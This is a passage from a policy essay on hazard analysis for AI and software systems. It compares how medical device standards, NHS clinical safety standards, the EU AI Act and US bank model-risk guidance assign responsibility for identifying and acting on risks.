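The second-ranked failure in the radiotherapy study, in which everyone leaves responsibility to someone else, can also happen with the hazard list. Suppose a lender generates a list of a thousand hazards for its scoring model. Hazard 874 is that an update might widen the gap in approval rates between two groups. Nobody reads that far, and a year later it happens. A refused applicant's lawyer can say that the lender had a written warning, and the managers can truthfully say that none of them knew about it. The list shows that somebody could have foreseen the harm, but it doesn't show who decided not to act.

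A long list of hazards can also make it hard for an investigator to tell whether a manager read an entry and chose to ignore it or missed it. With a short handmade analysis, the investigator can at least ask the author why a hazard received no attention.

The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues keeps some of the records an investigator would need. It creates an entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the language model must fill in each one or explain why it does not apply. The tool checks that each safety constraint names a responsible controller and flags vague words such as "adequate". It also logs each use of the model. If an analysis fails the checks, an engineer must record a reason before exporting it as a PDF.

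These safeguards do not make the analysis complete. The model also proposes the controllers, so if it leaves out the appeals office, the software creates no entries for that office. A constraint can name "the risk committee" even if no one on the committee has read or accepted it.

For each merged hazard, a company should therefore record who reviewed it, what that person decided and why. At 15 minutes each, 50 hazards take 12.5 hours, about as long as the handmade analysis of one stage of the image generator. The company should also keep the original list and a record of which entries it merged, so an outside reviewer can see what the merging removed. The reviewer inside the company needs the authority to delay a launch. Otherwise the record will only identify someone to blame. The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed had already described assessors who could not act on what they found.

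It also seems wise to have people write their own list before they see the model's, as happened in the radiotherapy study. This makes them think about the system themselves and lets the company see what the model added. The best use of the hours saved on drafting would be talking to applicants, caseworkers and others who know where the system goes wrong.

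## What law and regulators already require

Some organisations must do a hazard analysis. Makers of medical devices have long had to do one, and hospitals in England are supposed to do one for their software. From December 2027, the European Union will apply a similar duty to AI systems that score loan applicants, shortlist job candidates or help decide who gets benefits. England has the most useful compliance figures so far, and they show that most of these analyses can go unwritten even when they are required.

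### Medical devices

Most medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. They are allowed to use another approach, but the EU has harmonised the standard, so authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the matching parts of the law. The US Food and Drug Administration also recognises it.

The manufacturer describes the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. It compares each estimate with criteria it set beforehand. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to change the design, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. For insulin software, a built-in limit on the dose is a design change, an alarm is a protective measure, and a line in the manual is a warning. The manufacturer keeps the records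 in a risk management file and updates them with what it learns after the device goes on sale.

ISO 14971 and STPA define "hazard" differently. In ISO 14971, a hazard is a potential source of harm. The closest match to an STPA hazard is what ISO 14971 calls a "hazardous situation", in which someone is exposed to that source.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Melanomas that a program misses on dark skin clearly count as harm, but the definition fits badly if the program leaks a patient's photographs and causes only embarrassment. In 2023 the American and British standards bodies published a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, which discusses biased data, users who trust a system too much, and systems that keep learning after release. The guide gives manufacturers more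 causes of harm to look for, but they still use ISO 14971's definition of harm.

### England's clinical safety standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides clinical risk management between the companies that make digital products and the organisations that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to hospitals and other care providers. Both write a safety case report and keep a hazard log, which lists the hazards and what they have done about them. Both also rely on a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety.

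A manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own because the same software can be safe on one ward and dangerous on another. This arrangement works well when control is divided between manufacturer and hospital, because both parts of the analysis should be written down.

NHS organisations often deploy digital technology without the required safety cases. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments. The 25.6% that Cockburn cites is the share of fully assured technologies at the median organisation. Across all deployments with usable data, only 17.3% had both safety cases and about 70% had neither. The overall figure is lower because organisations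 with many systems tended to assure a smaller share of them.

Some of the replies help explain the gap. One organisation said it did not request the manufacturer's safety case when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default". Another reviewed its older systems only after a serious incident or when they underwent development. That policy works only if somebody notices the incident. A fault in QRISK2, software that estimates patients' risk of heart disease, produced wrong scores for at least 260,000 people between 2009 and 2016. Doctors cannot tell from a heart attack alone that a score was wrong years earlier, just as lenders cannot tell from a refused loan that the applicant would have repaid.

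The organisations reported these figures themselves and differed on what to count. NHS hospital trusts reported anything from three technologies to 1,115. A trust with safety cases for its five main patient-record systems and none for 95 other tools would report a rate of 100% if it counted only the five, and 5% if it counted everything. Several organisations used narrow definitions, so the true rate is probably lower than the reported one.

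A missing document also doesn't prove that nobody considered the risks. Oskrochi and colleagues did not test whether unassured systems harmed more patients, or judge the quality of the safety cases that existed, some of which may be lightly edited templates. Two of the four researchers earn money from clinical safety services, so they stand to gain if more of this work is done. However, the counts came from the NHS organisations, and such a large gap is hard to attribute to the researchers' financial interest.

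### Why a duty on paper had so little effect

Nobody monitors compliance centrally. NHS England writes in its review that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards. A body with that legal duty must consider the standard and should have a good reason for departing from it, but it does not have to comply in every case. NHS England's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, nevertheless calls the standards "legally required", and Oskrochi and colleagues treat them the same way.

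Parliament has since made stronger duties possible. Since July 2025 the law has allowed information standards that care bodies must follow, and since February 2026 these can also bind suppliers. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018 and have not yet been updated to use these powers. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026. In focus groups held before the consultation, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all supported keeping the requirements mandatory, but said that enforcement was too weak and that the standards did not deal adequately with AI.

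A named safety officer can answer an investigator's questions, but typically has only 9 to 12 hours of training. The officer may also have to tell a senior manager to delay a purchase, and without the authority to insist, can only record the danger.

Suppliers in NHS England's central assessment scheme face a stricter check. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, they must submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. NHS England's own safety group reviews these before it authorises the product's release, so it can notice a missing hazard log before patients are exposed to the product. A hospital could get much of the same benefit by refusing to sign a contract until it has read the manufacturer's safety case.

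Patients would still have trouble seeing the result. The researchers needed a legal right to information and several months just to count the safety cases. Thirty-six organisations first claimed an exemption, and 13 of them gave at least some answers after the researchers challenged the refusal. Oskrochi and colleagues recommend a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety cases. A patient's lawyer could then find out, without suing first, whether a manufacturer had considered a particular fault.

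### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act extends product-style risk management beyond physical safety. Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop them or market them under their own name. It puts health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, through the same process:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended.
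2. It estimates and evaluates those risks, including the risks of foreseeable misuse.
3. It adds risks that emerge from monitoring the system after release.
4. It adopts measures against them, starting with changes to the design.

The provider must then judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance, and repeat the process throughout the system's life.

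Article 9 covers less than a good STPA would, because it is limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. Suppose a benefits office allows its caseworkers two minutes to check each recommendation. The provider can warn the office that two minutes is too short, but it cannot hire more caseworkers. Another article requires the office to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to analyse the whole path from the provider's design to the office's staffing budget.

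The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap. A system counts as AI only if it infers how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. Avola, the Dutch benefits tool, would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although the city that uses it classes it as high risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably have fallen outside it too. England's clinical standards don't have this gap, since they cover health software whether or not it learns from data.

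### A draft standard that leaves the limit to the provider

European standards bodies are writing a standard to help providers meet Article 9. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes its principles from product safety. It treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and has separate clauses on identifying hazards, estimating risk, testing, and controlling what the tests reveal.

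The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but doesn't say what level is acceptable. One vendor of a credit-scoring model could tolerate wrongly refusing 1% of creditworthy applicants and another could tolerate 5%, and both could be following the process correctly. A regulator could at least compare the two limits and question the second vendor about its choice, which it couldn't do if the vendors had never written their limits down. An annex covers acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", so nobody has to follow it.

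The standard is late. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European Commission blamed delays in the AI standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* gives a publication date of 30 March 2027. Using the standard will be voluntary, but once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

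The legal duties have been delayed too. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. So there is no record of compliance with Article 9 to study yet. England's record is a warning, but EU authorities will have stronger enforcement powers. They will be able to order a system off the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

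### The separate rights assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to do a second analysis, which assesses the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to shortlist candidates does not have to do this assessment, although its software is high risk.

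The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what could harm them. It also describes who will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment therefore covers much of what Article 9 leaves out. For example, a bank could report that its risk committee never sees approval rates by group, a fact the vendor of the scoring model could not know.

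A deployer can complete the form without finding the hazards. The Dutch city, for example, completed a rights assessment of Avola without counting the tool's errors. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to trace each harm to a controller or to interview the people affected, although the preamble encourages some deployers to involve them. An STPA would be a good way to fill in the sections on harms and oversight, because it would show the deployer which decisions to ask about.

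The deployer must send the assessment's results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, most of which is public. A private bank doesn't have to publish anything, so an applicant it refuses is unlikely to see its assessment. But the applicant can complain to the authority and ask the bank to explain the AI system's role in the decision. These rights come closer to accountability than the assessment does, because the person affected can start the questioning.

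The penalty is less certain than for providers. The Act's list of breaches that carry the €15 million fine includes other deployer duties but not Article 27, so the penalty depends on what each member state sets.

### Whether a rights violation can be an acceptable risk

Some legal scholars object to Article 9's basic approach, which treats risks to rights like product-safety risks. Product safety rules let a manufacturer sell a device that will occasionally hurt someone, provided the remaining risk is small enough. They argue that this reasoning doesn't suit rights, because each person holds their own, and protecting thousands of other people doesn't make up for one person's loss.

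Suppose a benefits agency makes claimants prove their identity with a face scan. The scan works for 19,980 of 20,000 people. The other 20 have severe facial burns, and the software never recognises them, so they are locked out because of a disability. A risk table would show this as a failure rate of 0.1%, which a provider might well accept, even though the rate for those 20 people is 100%.

Another objection is that, under Article 9, the company that sells the system is the first to decide how much interference with a right is tolerable. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, and some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no limits. Courts apply this test to a particular interference.

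Defenders of the approach can reply that every institution that handles thousands of cases makes errors, including courts. An agency that refuses to set an acceptable error rate still has an error rate, but hasn't examined it. Article 9 also adds to existing protection without replacing it. The Act's preamble says that classifying a system as high risk doesn't make its use lawful under other laws, so the 20 claimants can still sue for discrimination after the provider has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

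The reply is convincing for mistakes that nobody can predict in the individual case, such as a clerk's typo that delays a payment. An agency can reasonably aim to keep such mistakes rare and correct them quickly. The reply fails for the face scan, because the agency can know in advance whom the system will exclude and can offer them another way to prove their identity. A provider should therefore not average such a group into an overall failure rate.

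STPA has an advantage here because it leaves out probabilities. Analysts would write a constraint that the agency must not refuse a claim because the software cannot recognise the claimant's face. That constraint protects all 20 people, and the agency can meet it by offering an appointment at a local office. The advantage disappears if engineers later turn the constraint into a maximum error rate, as they might with the tenant-screening program.

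### Bank guidance on model risk

In April 2026, US regulators replaced the guidance that large banks had followed since 2011 for managing their models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a bank's model refuses people who would have repaid, the bank's lost interest fits this definition. The applicants' losses fit it only if they lead to a cost for the bank, for example through a lawsuit.

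The main safeguard is validation. Reviewers check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. Validation and STPA would find different problems at the lender from the worked example:

| Problem | Model validation | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The score underestimates how many people in group B would repay | Can measure the error, if reviewers compare groups | Can suggest the error as a cause, but cannot measure it |
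| The vendor's update changes the risk that a score of 660 represents | Finds it if reviewers retest after the update | Finds the missing rule that the bank must retest first |
| The risk committee never sees approval rates by group | Likely to miss it, because the model works as expected | Finds the missing feedback |
| Loan officers confirm refusals without opening the file | Finds it only if reviewers study how staff use the model | Finds it as an unsafe control action |

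A bank would do best to use both, with its reviewers relying on STPA to decide what to measure. The guidance allows for this, since it notes that an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it and that models sharing data or assumptions can fail together.

It also contains a principle called "effective challenge", which many companies using STPA could copy. The model is criticised by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed often had the expertise but lacked the standing to get changes made.

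Banks decide how closely to examine a model partly by its "materiality", which depends on its purpose and on how much business it affects. Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets has $30 million in personal loans of $3,000 each. The loans are 0.05% of its assets, so the bank could treat the model that scores applicants as immaterial and do little more than list and monitor it. But that model has decided the outcome for 10,000 borrowers and everyone it refused. The bank would examine it much more closely if it used a hazard analysis that started from the applicants' losses.

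The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new text drops explicit duties for boards of directors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reports in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The bulletin's appendix covered compliance as well as the bank's own safety.

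Like the AI Act, the guidance excludes software that only applies fixed rules. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November 2026, the OCC (2026) filled part of that gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. It suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure and how much power the software has, rather than how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple program that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

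This is much closer to STPA, and so is the framework's treatment of human oversight. A person who monitors the software needs the authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may also consider whether a decision is reversible and how it affects customers. But this framework sets no enforceable requirements either. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers for examining AI.

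Other countries have gone further in naming who is responsible. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use approved internal models to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. British law can hold such managers personally accountable. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that would have every financial institution keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. In the EU, a bank that uses AI to score people's credit will also have to meet the AI Act's duties for deployers.

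### The duties side by side

| Regime | Who must analyse | Who signs | Who may read the result | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (ISO 14971) | The manufacturer | People to whom the manufacturer gives that authority | Regulators and certification bodies | Authorities can keep the device off the market |
| NHS software (DCB0129 and DCB0160) | The manufacturer and each care organisation | A clinical safety officer on each side | The buyer, and sometimes NHS England; others may need a freedom of information request | Usually nothing, though a claimant could use the breach in court |
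| AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | The provider | Whoever signs the declaration that the system meets the Act | National authorities | A fine, or an order to correct or withdraw the system |
| AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Nobody in particular | The national authority; the public sees a summary from most public authorities | Penalties that each member state sets |
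| US bank guidance on models | Mainly large banks, by choice | Whoever the bank chooses | The bank's managers, auditors and examiners | Nothing for the breach alone |

None of these regimes requires STPA. ISO's companion guidance to its medical-device standard describes several techniques, including FMEA and fault trees, and leaves manufacturers free to choose. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* makes the user of each standard responsible for deciding how to meet it. The AI Act and the US bank guidance do not prescribe a hazard analysis method.

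An STPA alone would not satisfy Article 9 or ISO 14971, because both also require an estimate of risk. A provider could use STPA to find the hazards and then estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. A lender, for example, could estimate how often it wrongly refuses applicants just below its cut-off by approving a small random sample of them and recording how many repay.
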